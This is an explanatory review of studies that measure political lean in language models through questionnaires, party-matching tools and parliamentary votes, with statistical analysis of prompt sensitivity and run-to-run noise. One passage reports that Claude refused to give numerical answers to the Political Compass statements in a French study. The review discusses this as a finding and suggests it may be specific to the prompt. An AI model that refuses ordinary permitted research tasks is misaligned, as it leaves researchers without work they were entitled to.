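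Later studies suggest that small changes matter less for some models and tasks. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote for or against parliamentary motions and reworded the prompt. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote, but the votes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were highly stable, and the models' overall political positions held under every wording. GPT-3.5 had been much less consistent on the Political Compass, possibly because a motion is more specific than a statement such as "all authority should be questioned".

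In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had current chatbots rate 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 twice a day for a month. The actions appeared in the same order in both runs on a given day and in a new order the next day. Ratings differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action between runs on the same day, and by 0.08 to 0.20 points more from one day to the next. Vasilyev attributes most of that increase to the new order. The effect is small, but reordering the items is a milder test than rephrasing them.

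### The same statements as writing tasks

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post or an answer on a podcast. They again used ten versions of the prompt. Each version still told the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment did not allow neutrality. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched the researchers' on 199 of 200 texts, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the results.

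GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with the same 19 in free text. Mistral made the same switch on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The pattern suggests a tendency to agree in multiple choice, to disagree in free text, or both, but the experiment can't show which.

Testing only one format can hide the effect of format. Mistral's answers agreed with one of the statements under all ten multiple-choice phrasings and disagreed with it under all ten writing prompts, so a researcher who tested only multiple choice would have found the answer completely consistent.

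Röttger and colleagues conclude that both models generally became more right-leaning and more libertarian in free text, but the evidence for the rightward shift is weak. They report that 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes on economic statements and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right, which works out to 4 of 6 statements and 7 of 10. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least this many would go right about 34% and 17% of the time, respectively. GPT-3.5's shift toward libertarian answers, on 11 of 13 social statements, is much harder to attribute to chance.

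The experiment covered only two models, so its results could have reflected their peculiarities. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) collected 156,000 answers to the Political Compass from six models, using 420 variations of the prompt, and also found differences between multiple-choice and free-text results. The models often gave similar justifications across prompts, even when their final stances differed.

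### Claims about particular uses

Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models in situations that resemble real use, check how much small changes alter the results, and make "local" instead of "global" claims. For example, instead of the global claim that GPT-3.5 is left-libertarian, a researcher could report that GPT-3.5, when told to pick an option, landed in the left-libertarian quadrant under ten English phrasings in January 2024. A test of whether chatbots slant the texts people write with them should examine such texts. *IssueBench* (2025) does this with 2.49 million writing requests modelled on real conversations. Rozado, whose earlier studies relied on questionnaires, wrote in January 2025 that forced choices do not accurately reflect how people normally use these systems.

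The case for local claims has become stronger since 2024. None of the ten phrasings moved a model out of the left-libertarian quadrant, but one added sentence about the user can. Törnberg and Schimmel also gave their six models the Political Compass and scored the answers from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six leaned left by default. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, five crossed to the right. GPT-5, for example, moved from −1.07 to +0.47. The sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50 and stayed on the left. The added sentence does more than reword the question, because it gives the model new information. Still, the result shows that a default score does not predict what every user will see.

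Changing the task can also change the result. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the leading models in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. When they voted on real referendums, they agreed with the Centre party more, by 22 points. Part of the change may come from a cautious tendency to vote no, since left-wing parties more often recommend a yes vote. Grok, for example, voted no on 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones. The comparison covers only eight models, and the number of answer options fell from four to two, but the questionnaire scores were a poor guide to how these models voted.

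Applied too strictly, the advice would make every result useless outside the exact prompt that produced it. The phrasing experiment supports a somewhat broader claim, because the quadrant stayed the same even though the coordinates changed. A reasonable compromise is to claim only what stayed the same across the variations a study tested, and to name those variations.

### A measure based on political science

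Faulborn and colleagues built variation in wording into their test. They gave each model 89 statements, 62 from the Political Compass and 27 from the joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running academic surveys. They used each statement in its original form, in a reworded form and as its political opposite. They combined each form with ten openings, including a polite request, an emotional appeal and no opening, which made 30 versions of every statement. They ran each version three times on 11 models and collected 88,110 responses.

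Nine of the ten openings allowed free text. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled answers to sort these texts into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated. They kept only the labels assigned with at least 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. The tenth asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and shifted the scores considerably relative to the others, but in no consistent direction. This supports Röttger and colleagues' finding about answer formats.

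Despite this variation, most of the instruction-tuned models still leaned left, and no model was clearly on the right. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, while GPT-4 was close to the centre. The most left-leaning models scored only about halfway between the centre and the left end of the scale.

Compared with the academic survey items, the Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall lean and the cultural lean of several other models. The two instruments still ranked the models similarly. The rank correlations that Faulborn and colleagues report imply that the instruments agreed on the order of about 47 of the 55 possible pairs of models on economic issues and about 44 on cultural ones.

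The new measure also has weaknesses. Two of the researchers decided which side each statement belonged to, and the opposites are not always evenly matched. In their published example, the original statement favours a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections, and its opposite calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament. One of the two must count as left-wing, and here it is the second, although many mainstream conservatives would also choose it. Such pairs can make a model look further left than it is.

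GPT-4's central score is also ambiguous, because the formula includes neutral answers in the total. A model that gave neutral answers 80% of the time and left-wing answers the other 20% would score −0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1, close to the centre, even though it never took the right-wing side. Faulborn and colleagues interpret GPT-4's position as impartiality, but they tested its June 2023 version, which had given Röttger and colleagues no valid answers when it was not forced to choose. Its score could reflect balanced opinions or a habit of not giving any. Reporting the share of neutral answers separately, as Timoneda does with refusals, would distinguish the two.

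## Matching models to European parties with repeated sampling

When a model's position on a statement changes with the wording, researchers can average over the wordings, as Faulborn and colleagues did, or drop the statement. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They put 239 statements from party questionnaires in seven European countries to six models, presenting each statement in 72 ways and collecting 30 answers each time. They then assessed a model's politics only on the statements where its position was consistent. The larger models still leaned left, but not on every subject.

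### How a statement passes

The questionnaires come from parliamentary elections in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland, and Ceron and colleagues used English translations of all the statements. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote two versions with the opposite meaning, one by adding "not" and the other by changing a verb or an adjective. The researchers put all six versions into six instructions. Some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed, and others asked whether the opinion was "beneficial" or "harmful" to society in the long run. Each instruction appeared with its two labels in both orders, and none offered a neutral option.

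Under a given instruction, a statement passes if it meets five conditions:

- The 30 answers to the same prompt clearly favour one side.
- The paraphrases produce the same position as the original.
- The negated version produces the opposite position.
- The version with the opposite meaning also produces the opposite position.
- Swapping the two labels leaves the position unchanged.

The 30 repetitions deal with sampling noise, while the rewritten statements and swapped labels deal with wording effects.

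To decide whether the answers clearly favour one side, Ceron and colleagues used the bootstrap, the resampling method also used in the 2023 study of ChatGPT. It gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of answers in favour. The model passes if both 45% and 55% lie outside that interval, which is stricter than excluding 50% alone. With 30 usable answers, about 22 must be on the same side for the model to pass.

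A consistent respondent can fail the condition about opposite meanings. One German statement in the collection is that air traffic should be taxed more heavily. If the opposite version replaces "more" with "less", someone happy with the current tax will reject both.

### A coin-flip illustration

A coin-toss calculation, which is not the study's own test, illustrates how many matching answers it takes to detect a preference. If a model has no preference, it is equally likely to answer "agree" or "disagree" each time. The chance that at least 20 of 30 answers fall on the same side is then 9.9%, and the chance that at least 21 do is 4.3%. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher therefore needs at least 21 matching answers out of 30 to rule out an even split.

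Six unanimous answers are also enough to rule out an even split, because a fair coin lands on the same side six times in a row only 3.1% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). Five are not enough, because the same calculation gives 6.3%. A single answer can never rule out an even split, because it is unanimous whatever the model's preference.

Six answers are much less reliable than 30 for detecting a preference. A model that agrees 80% of the time has only a 26% chance of agreeing six times in a row (0.8⁶), but about a 94% chance of agreeing at least 21 times out of 30. Even with 30 answers, the test often misses a weak preference. A model that agrees 60% of the time has only about an 18% chance of reaching 21, so failing the test doesn't show that a model has no preference.

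Some statements will also pass by chance. A model that chose every answer by coin flip would reach 21 matching answers on about ten of the 239 statements. A threshold of 22 would reduce that to about four, and the conditions on wording would remove most of those.

Unlike the coin calculation, the bootstrap lets a model pass with only one usable answer. Ceron and colleagues removed unclear answers before resampling and set no minimum for how many had to remain. If only one remained, every resample would contain just that answer, and the interval would have no width. This was probably rare, because they had selected instructions that produced many usable answers.

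### How models and people scored

The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, along with Mistral 7B, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5. The "7B" in Mistral 7B means that the model has about 7 billion parameters, the values it learns in training. For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements in four versions each: the original, a paraphrase, the negation and the opposite.

The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when the answers tend to be opposite. A consistent respondent should therefore score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on the reversed versions. The last column gives the share of the 239 original statements on which a model took the same position under all six instructions.

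| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning | Same under all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 51.8% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57.3% |

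If "agree" and "disagree" were equally common, a kappa of −0.69 would mean that the students reversed their position on about 85% of the negated statements. Llama 2 70B's −0.36 would correspond to about 68%, and Mistral's −0.10 to 55%, just above the 50% expected from guessing.

Llama 2 70B is the best example of why repeated sampling is not enough. It clearly favoured one side on more than 80% of the statements and handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but it often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Sampling the original statement more times would only have made that inconsistent position look firmer.

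The students are a rough benchmark because there were only six of them, five were not native English speakers, and the statements were translated from other countries' election campaigns. A larger group of native speakers might have done better on the negations, which would widen the gap between people and models.

### The lean that remains

Ceron and colleagues next compared the reliable answers with those of the parties. They sorted the parties into left, centre and right using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties' positions, except in Switzerland, which the survey doesn't cover.

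Left-leaning and centrist parties agreed with the questionnaire statements more often than right-leaning parties did, so a model that agreed with everything would look left-wing. To rule this out, Ceron and colleagues examined "agree" and "disagree" answers separately. The reliable disagreements of Llama 2 70B matched left-leaning parties at a rate of 10%, centrist parties at 5.1% and right-leaning parties at 2.5%. The rates are low because they count only reliable disagreements, but a habit of agreeing cannot produce this pattern. They concluded that only the two largest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, reliably leaned left.

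They also labelled the statements by policy area and measured whether each model supported or opposed the policy. The four larger models in the test had these positions:

| Policy area | Position on reliable statements |
|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | Strong support |
| Liberal society | Strong support |
| Environmental protection | Clear support from GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, moderate support from the two Llama models |
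| Law and order | Support from GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models; too few reliable answers from Flan-T5 |
| Liberal economic policy | Moderate support |
| Restrictive financial policy | Moderate support |
| Restrictive migration policy | No clear position |
| Open foreign policy | No clear position, except for support from Flan-T5 |

The models' support for law and order and economic liberalism is more typical of right-wing parties, so "left" describes their views on welfare, social freedom and the environment, but not all their positions. Migration, which sharply divides left and right in Europe, contributed almost nothing to their leftward lean.

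The finding on law and order is less certain than the one on welfare. It comes from at most 19 statements, compared with 38 on the welfare state, and the three people who assigned the labels agreed least often in this area. The position on migration comes from at most 16 statements, and a score near zero can mean that a model's answers offset each other or that few of them were reliable.

Dropping unreliable statements also changes what the test measures. A model that agrees with left-wing statements 60% of the time has a real lean, but most of those statements would fail the sampling condition and be dropped. Each model also keeps a different set of statements, so differences between models partly reflect which statements were kept. Ceron and colleagues note that filtering made most models' results vary less between instructions, and they treat this as support for the method. Some of that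 improvement is automatic because the filter selects statements with stable answers.

### Later comparisons with parties

Other researchers have compared models with individual parties instead of broad groups. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) used the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election, in German and English. To prevent evasive answers, they supplied the first words of the model's reply, "My opinion in one word:". In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) combined 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one federal election.

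*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, from January 2026, used 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments instead of questionnaires. The models voted on the text of the motions, without the introductions or supporting arguments. The table also includes the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat study by Kurtulus and Kruspe.

| Study | Models | Answers per prompt | Closest parties | Furthest parties | Reported uncertainty |
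|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rettenberger and colleagues | Five open models: Mistral 7B and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3 | No repetition reported | Greens overall | AfD | Spread between models, not runs |
| Batzner and colleagues | Six commercial models: two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere | 10 at temperature 0 and 10 at temperature 1 | Greens for four models, Social Democrats for two | AfD | Upper limits on the standard deviation |
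| Kurtulus and Kruspe | GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and Grok 3 mini | 100 at temperature 0 | Greens or Social Democrats | AfD | Variation for single statements, but no margin of error for party scores |
| *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* | Eight general models, plus one Norwegian and one Spanish model | One at temperature 0 | Left-wing and green parties | PVV and FvD; Høyre and the Progress Party; PP and Vox | None for agreement with parties |

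The later studies found the same political lean as the German and Dutch studies from early 2023, but with many more models and questions. A single questionnaire or unlucky run is unlikely to have produced all of these results. However, the parliamentary study includes no models newer than 2024, so it doesn't describe the leading systems of 2026.

The studies are less informative about uncertainty. Rettenberger and colleagues report average standard deviations of 7.4 percentage points in German and 5.2 in English and conclude that the models' biases persist "across different queries and evaluations". But those figures measure how much the five models differ from one another, so they don't show how much each model's answers would change on a second run.

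Batzner and colleagues measured the variation between repeated runs. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of every party score was below 2 percentage points, so the average of ten runs has a standard error below about 0.6 points. They also reported "minor to no differences" between the two temperatures, which is true of most models but not of Claude 2.1. Its agreement with the Greens differed by 5.5 points between the settings, and its agreement with the AfD differed by 4.6 points in the other direction. The gap between the two parties, which was only 5.6 points at temperature 0, therefore changed by about 10 points.

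The parliamentary study also placed models and parties on a map with an economic axis and a social axis. For the Dutch motions, the models were near moderate or mildly traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, on the social axis. The same models agreed most with left-wing parties, such as the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, when matching votes were counted directly. As with the Swiss questionnaire, the calculation method affects whether the models look left-wing or moderate.

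### Why agreement with a party can mislead

Batzner and colleagues calculated agreement under the official Wahl-O-Mat rule, which gives half credit for neutral answers, and again with credit for identical answers only. Half credit hides both a model's caution and its political lean.

| Model | Greens, official rule | AfD, official rule | Greens, identical answers | AfD, identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
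| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 34.6% | 60.9% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.4% | 45.8% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 13.6% | 4.2% |

Claude 2.1 stayed neutral on most statements and received half a point for each neutral answer under the official rule, which makes it appear to agree with more than half of either party's positions.

Combining the two scores also shows how often a model took the opposite side from a party. The official score is the share of identical answers plus half the share where only one of the two is neutral. For Claude 3 Sonnet and the Greens, that second share is 2 × (63.4 − 27.0) = 72.8%, which leaves 100 − 27.0 − 72.8 = 0.2% of statements on which they contradicted each other. The same calculation gives 13.9% for the AfD. Claude 3 Sonnet rarely took a side, but when it did, it almost never opposed the Greens. Neither pattern is clear from its official scores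 of 63% for the Greens and 46% for the AfD.

Parties also share many positions, so few statements distinguish them. Suppose two parties give the same answer to 30 of 38 statements and opposite answers to the other eight. A model that sides with the first party on five of those eight and with the second on three will agree with the first 5.3 percentage points more often overall. Eight coin flips would split at least that unevenly 73% of the time. The model's high agreement with both parties may be solid evidence of its general direction, but the small lead is very weak evidence that it is closer to the first party.

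The choice of statements adds an error that repeating the test can't reduce. Suppose a model matches one of two parties but not the other on a quarter of the statements. If the statements were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of the gap between the parties would be about 8 percentage points for 38 statements and 2.4 points for 418. Cohere's Command R+ agreed with the Social Democrats on 70.9% of the statements and with the Greens on 70.0%. Both scores hardly varied between runs, but another selection of 418 statements could easily have reversed their order.

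With 2,701 motions, the size of the Dutch set, the same standard error would be about 1 point. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* includes all motions from a given period, so its main advantage over a questionnaire is that no expert selects the items. But votes in parliament reflect more than ideology, since governing parties often vote against opposition motions for tactical reasons. A model that votes for most motions will also tend to match whichever parties do the same. A simulated model that votes for every motion, like the always-agreeing one that Ceron and colleagues used, would show how much of the match comes from this tendency.

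Some first places in the later studies are as uncertain as the Greens' was in the 2023 German runs. In German, Llama 3 70B scored 88.2% agreement with the Greens and 86.8% with the Pirate Party, a difference of one point out of 76. In English, its closest match was the pro-European party Volt, at 90.8%. In Kurtulus and Kruspe's results, Grok scored 66% agreement with the Greens and 63% with the Social Democrats, a difference of a single statement.

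The language of the prompt can shift all the scores at once. When Kurtulus and Kruspe switched from English to German, the share of GPT-3.5's answers that matched the party's rose from 58% to 84% for the Greens and from 11% to 26% for the AfD. Since the model can't have moved politically toward both parties, it most plausibly gave fewer neutral answers in German, as most of Rettenberger and colleagues' models did.

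The choice of parties also affects the results. Rettenberger and colleagues converted average agreement into seats in the 720-member European Parliament, and the Green group received 280. Five of the 14 parties compared belonged to that group. A model that agreed equally with all 14 would have given it 257 seats, so most of its 280 seats reflect how many of its parties were included rather than the models' opinions.

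Finally, differences in consistency between models can be mistaken for differences in political lean. Rettenberger and colleagues found the strongest lean in Llama 3 70B, one of their two largest models. *Large Means Left* (2025), a follow-up that also used the Wahl-O-Mat, reports that bias increases with parameter count. But Ceron and colleagues found that smaller models answer less consistently. Inconsistent answers can hide a lean, as they may have done in Rozado's base models, so a small model would look more moderate than a large one with the same underlying lean. Comparing the models only on statements that all of them answer reliably would help to show whether larger models lean more strongly or just answer more consistently.

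## How much identical runs differ, and how many are needed

Averaging several runs reduces sampling noise at a rate that a simple formula describes. If single runs scatter around a model's long-run average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent runs has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

About 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run average, a distance called the 95% margin of error. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

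A respondent who picks every answer at random is a useful benchmark. Under the weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, this respondent's Political Compass score has a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, which gives standard deviations of 1.98 and 1.24. The mean economic score over ten runs has a standard error of 1.98 / √10 ≈ 0.63 points and a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.63 ≈ 1.2 points.

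| Runs | Economic margin when guessing | Social margin when guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.9 | ±2.4 |
| 10 | ±1.2 | ±0.8 |
| 20 | ±0.9 | ±0.5 |
| 100 | ±0.4 | ±0.2 |

The economic score is noisier because it depends on 18 statements, compared with 43 for the social score, so each one counts for more. Switching the answer to one statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

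A model that answers at random averages zero on both axes, so a single run puts it in the left-libertarian quadrant about one time in four. But the 24 chatbots Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Random answers would score that far left in about 3% of runs, and both that far left and that libertarian in far fewer than one in 10,000. One run can therefore show that a model isn't answering at random, even if it gives only a rough estimate of the model's position.

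A model that swung between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would vary more across identical runs than one that guessed at random, and a model whose early answers influenced its later ones could too. In practice, most models vary much less than a random guesser.

### Ten identical runs of 26 models

The best evidence on how much identical runs differ comes from an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, first released in January 2026 and revised in March. They gave 26 models the Political Compass Test ten times each, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The prompt contained one statement and asked only for an answer code. These are the results for six of the models.

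| Model | Economic average | Standard deviation | Social average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.62 | 0.00 | −5.51 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | −5.39 | 0.30 | −6.07 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4 | −0.44 | 0.39 | −5.81 | 0.28 |
| Command R | −1.42 | 0.66 | +0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.54 | 0.71 | −7.79 | 0.73 |
| MiniMax-01 | −2.04 | 0.89 | −3.28 | 0.33 |

Across all 26 models, the median standard deviation was 0.39 points on the economic axis, about a fifth of a guesser's, and 0.31 on the social axis, about a quarter of a guesser's. For a typical model, the margin of error on the economic axis is therefore about ±0.8 points for one run and about ±0.2 for an average of ten. For MiniMax-01, which had the noisiest economic score, the margins are about ±1.8 and ±0.6.

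Four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, got the same economic score in all ten runs, probably because they strongly favoured one answer to nearly every economic statement. Their social scores varied slightly, so the runs were not ten copies of one stored response. Larger models were not always more stable. Granite 3.3 8B, a small model from IBM, varied less than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both axes.

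Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If a model's standard deviation over ten runs is 0.39, its long-run value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.71. A researcher who estimates the noise from the same ten runs should also multiply the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96 to get a 95% margin. The noise can't be estimated from a single run, so the reader has to use an estimate from a study like this.

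### Twenty runs of 11 systems in French

In a study reported in June 2026, Hanna and Hanna used more repetitions, putting a French version of the Political Compass statements to 11 systems 20 times each. The systems were ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, Qwen, two versions of Grok, three versions of Llama accessed through a third-party website, and Meta AI, the company's own assistant, which is based on Llama 4. The prompt required a number from 1 to 4 for each statement, prohibited explanations, and told the system not to answer as a neutral observer.

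For most systems, the running average settled within 5 to 10 runs. Llama 3.1 and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek took longer on the economic axis. Hanna and Hanna conclude that 20 runs leave a comfortable safety margin.

A running average flattens no matter how noisy the runs are, because each new run counts for less. If the tenth run scores one point away from the average of the previous nine, it moves that average by only 0.1. Motoki and colleagues had drawn similar curves for GPT-4 and judged that theirs needed about 100 runs to settle. The two judgments don't necessarily conflict, since "settled" has no fixed meaning. The standard error is a better guide because it measures the remaining uncertainty.

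Hanna and Hanna also used the 20 runs to test whether the systems differed from one another by more than chance. Eleven systems form 55 pairs. Even if no systems differed, 55 tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on each axis, so the researchers set a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 55, or about 0.0009. By that standard, 38 pairs differed on the economic axis and 41 on the social axis. The pairwise results imply that 49 pairs differed on at least one axis. The six that differed on neither included ChatGPT with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek with Meta AI.

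Hanna and Hanna write that Grok 4.2 differed from every other system on both axes, but in their table Grok 4.2 and Llama 3.1 did not differ significantly on the social axis (p = 0.0065). Llama 3.1's answers were among the most variable in the study. Such variation makes real differences harder to detect, so two models may differ even when the test finds no significant difference.

Claude is absent because it refused to give the numerical answers, even after several attempts. Hanna and Hanna treat this refusal as a result. It may reflect their prompt more than Claude in general, since Claude 4 Sonnet completed the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, whose prompt did not cover all 62 statements at once or prohibit neutrality.

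The design has weaknesses that more runs would not correct. Each run put all 62 statements in one prompt, always in the same order, so any influence of early answers on later ones was present in all 20 runs. The study also used ChatGPT and Grok 4.1 through their websites in "auto" mode, in which the service chooses the model version. The 20 runs for each could therefore include answers from more than one version, and their average would then describe a mixture of versions.

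The same underlying model may score differently on different websites. Meta AI is based on Llama 4, yet the two differed significantly on both axes. Hidden instructions or filters on one of the websites, or different versions of the model, could explain the gap. Testing only one website would have given a precise score without revealing this difference.

### What a high eta-squared means

Sakhawat and colleagues summarise their repeated runs with eta-squared (η²), the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between models. It was 0.899 for the economic axis and 0.955 for the social axis. Hanna and Hanna, who used a rank-based test, obtained 0.75 and 0.82.

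An approximate calculation shows where the first of these figures comes from. In the audit, the models' economic averages had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, while the runs of a single model had a typical standard deviation of about 0.5. Squaring both gives

$$\eta^2 \approx \frac{1.4^2}{1.4^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{1.96}{2.21} \approx 0.89$$

A high value means the models' scores are far apart compared with the noise. Two models' scores from one randomly chosen run each would then usually be in the same order as their long-run averages.

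However, eta-squared depends on which models the researchers include, so it is not a margin of error. If the same test with the same noise of 0.5 points had covered only models whose averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, η² would have been 0.5, even though each run would have been just as precise. Adding one extreme model raises η² without making any score more reliable.

Single runs also can't reliably rank models whose averages are close. In the audit, Qwen3 235B averaged −3.97 on the economic axis and Phi 3.5 averaged −4.03. Their single runs had standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.34, so the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √(0.58² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.67, about ten times the 0.06 gap between their averages. Even if those averages are right, one run of each would put the models in the wrong order about 46% of the time.

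A high η² does not rule out systematic error. If a prompt shifted all the models two points to the left, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would η².

The same problem affects the audit's second experiment, which tested wording. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models the ten openings that Röttger and colleagues had used, and the choice of opening accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in economic scores. But Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.03, while the other six models scored between −2.5 and −6.3. With a spread that wide, even a noticeable wording effect would account for only a small percentage of the variation. The percentage also includes only shifts that the models share, so if an opening moves one model left and another right, the effects cancel out.

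The spread within each model is better evidence that these openings mattered little. The standard deviation of the economic score over the ten openings ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 points across models. The researchers ran each opening only once per model, so this spread includes sampling noise as well as any effect of wording, yet it is no larger than the spread typical of identical runs.

Comparing the two experiments shows a larger shift. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested in both, averaged −5.32 on the economic axis over ten identical runs without an opening line and −6.31 over the ten runs with one. This one-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The added line could have caused it, or the model could have changed between the experiments if they were run at different times. Either way, someone who had seen only the first ten runs would have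 put the margin at about half a point.

### Temperature and other generation settings

The study by Kamal and colleagues seems to support the view that noise is small, but it addresses a slightly different question. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3. They used two values for each of three settings: temperature; top-k, which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens; and the number of beams, which is how many candidate texts the software develops in parallel before choosing one. The eight combinations of settings and the ten openings from Röttger and colleagues gave 80 tests per model.

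Temperature and top-k had no significant effect on any model's Political Compass scores. The number of beams affected Falcon's scores on both axes. The results table also shows a significant effect on Llama 3's social score (p = 0.00014), which the paper's text does not mention.

These tests compare average scores under two settings. A higher temperature could make single runs vary more without changing the average. Kamal and colleagues planned one test for each combination of model, opening and settings, so they had no identical runs from which to measure that variation.

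There is also reason to suspect that the temperature setting was inactive. On 8 Values, another political questionnaire in the study, Falcon and Mistral each had the same average scores at both temperatures, to within the computer's rounding error. This would be very unlikely if the answers were drawn at random, but expected if the software ignored the temperature and always chose the most probable text. If so, the finding is not evidence about sampling noise.

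The evidence for an effect of phrasing is firmer. The choice of opening had a significant effect on the economic score of all four models, but on the social score of only one, Gemma. The statistics don't show how large the effect is in points. In the final abstract, Kamal and colleagues argue that the tests are questionable for models because people don't change their answers when a question begins "state your opinion" instead of "answer this question". This is an assumption about people, since they did not test any.

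The same ten openings mattered in this study but hardly at all in the audit. The audit's seven models were mostly much larger and newer, which could have made them less sensitive. The analyses also differed. Kamal and colleagues tested each model separately for any change in its scores, while the audit's percentage compares changes common to all seven models with the gaps between those models. A small effect can therefore be statistically clear in the first analysis and negligible in the second.

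### When one run is enough and when it misleads

A single run is usually enough to find a model's quadrant. In the audit's repeated runs, 23 of the 26 models had averages more than four standard deviations from both axes, so any one run is very unlikely to put them in the wrong quadrant. The other three were MiniMax-01, Grok 4 and Command R. If their scores follow a bell curve, MiniMax-01 would land right of the economic centre in about one run in 90, and Grok 4 in about one in eight.

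Command R was the only one of the audit's 26 models outside the left-libertarian quadrant. Its average fell in the authoritarian left, but this is the audit's least certain classification. The average of +0.58 on the social axis is less than one standard deviation from zero, so almost a quarter of single runs would place the model in the left-libertarian quadrant. Even with ten runs, the 95% margin is ±0.56, so the interval only just excludes zero.

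The audit's abstract puts 96.3% of models in the left-libertarian quadrant, but the detailed results give 25 of 26, or 96.2%. Adding the seven models from the wording experiment makes it 31 of 33, or 93.9%, because one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored on the libertarian right. The general finding still holds, but the percentage for all 33 models better describes the results.

Rankings need more runs than quadrants do. The number depends on the true gap $d$ between two models and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their single runs:

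$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

With this many runs of each model, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The factor of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is typical of the economic scores in the audit.

| True gap between two models | Runs needed of each model |
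|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.25 points | 63 |
| 0.1 points | 392 |

The smallest run counts are enough only if the researcher already knows how much the models' scores vary between runs. Distinguishing Qwen3 235B from Phi 3.5, which differ by 0.06 points, would take nearly 900 runs of each. A gap that small on a 20-point scale has no political meaning, so it would be better to report the two models as tied.

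Answers to individual statements are the least reliable part of a single run. Hanna and Hanna report an average and a standard deviation for the statements on which each system varied most. For the statement that land shouldn't be a commodity, ChatGPT's figures can only mean that it chose "agree" 11 times and "disagree" nine times. Two researchers who each asked once could easily have recorded opposite opinions. If the true split is 55 to 45, a researcher would need almost 800 answers for an 80% chance of showing that ChatGPT gives one answer more often than the other.

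Answers to other statements hardly vary. Of the 220 answers to the statement that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce, 219 were "strongly disagree". The systems also differ in how consistently they answer. Qwen gave the same answer in all 20 runs to 53 of the 62 statements, and Llama 3.1 did so for only four. An answer quoted from a single run of Qwen would therefore usually be representative, while one from Llama 3.1 might not be, and readers can't tell from one answer whether it is representative.

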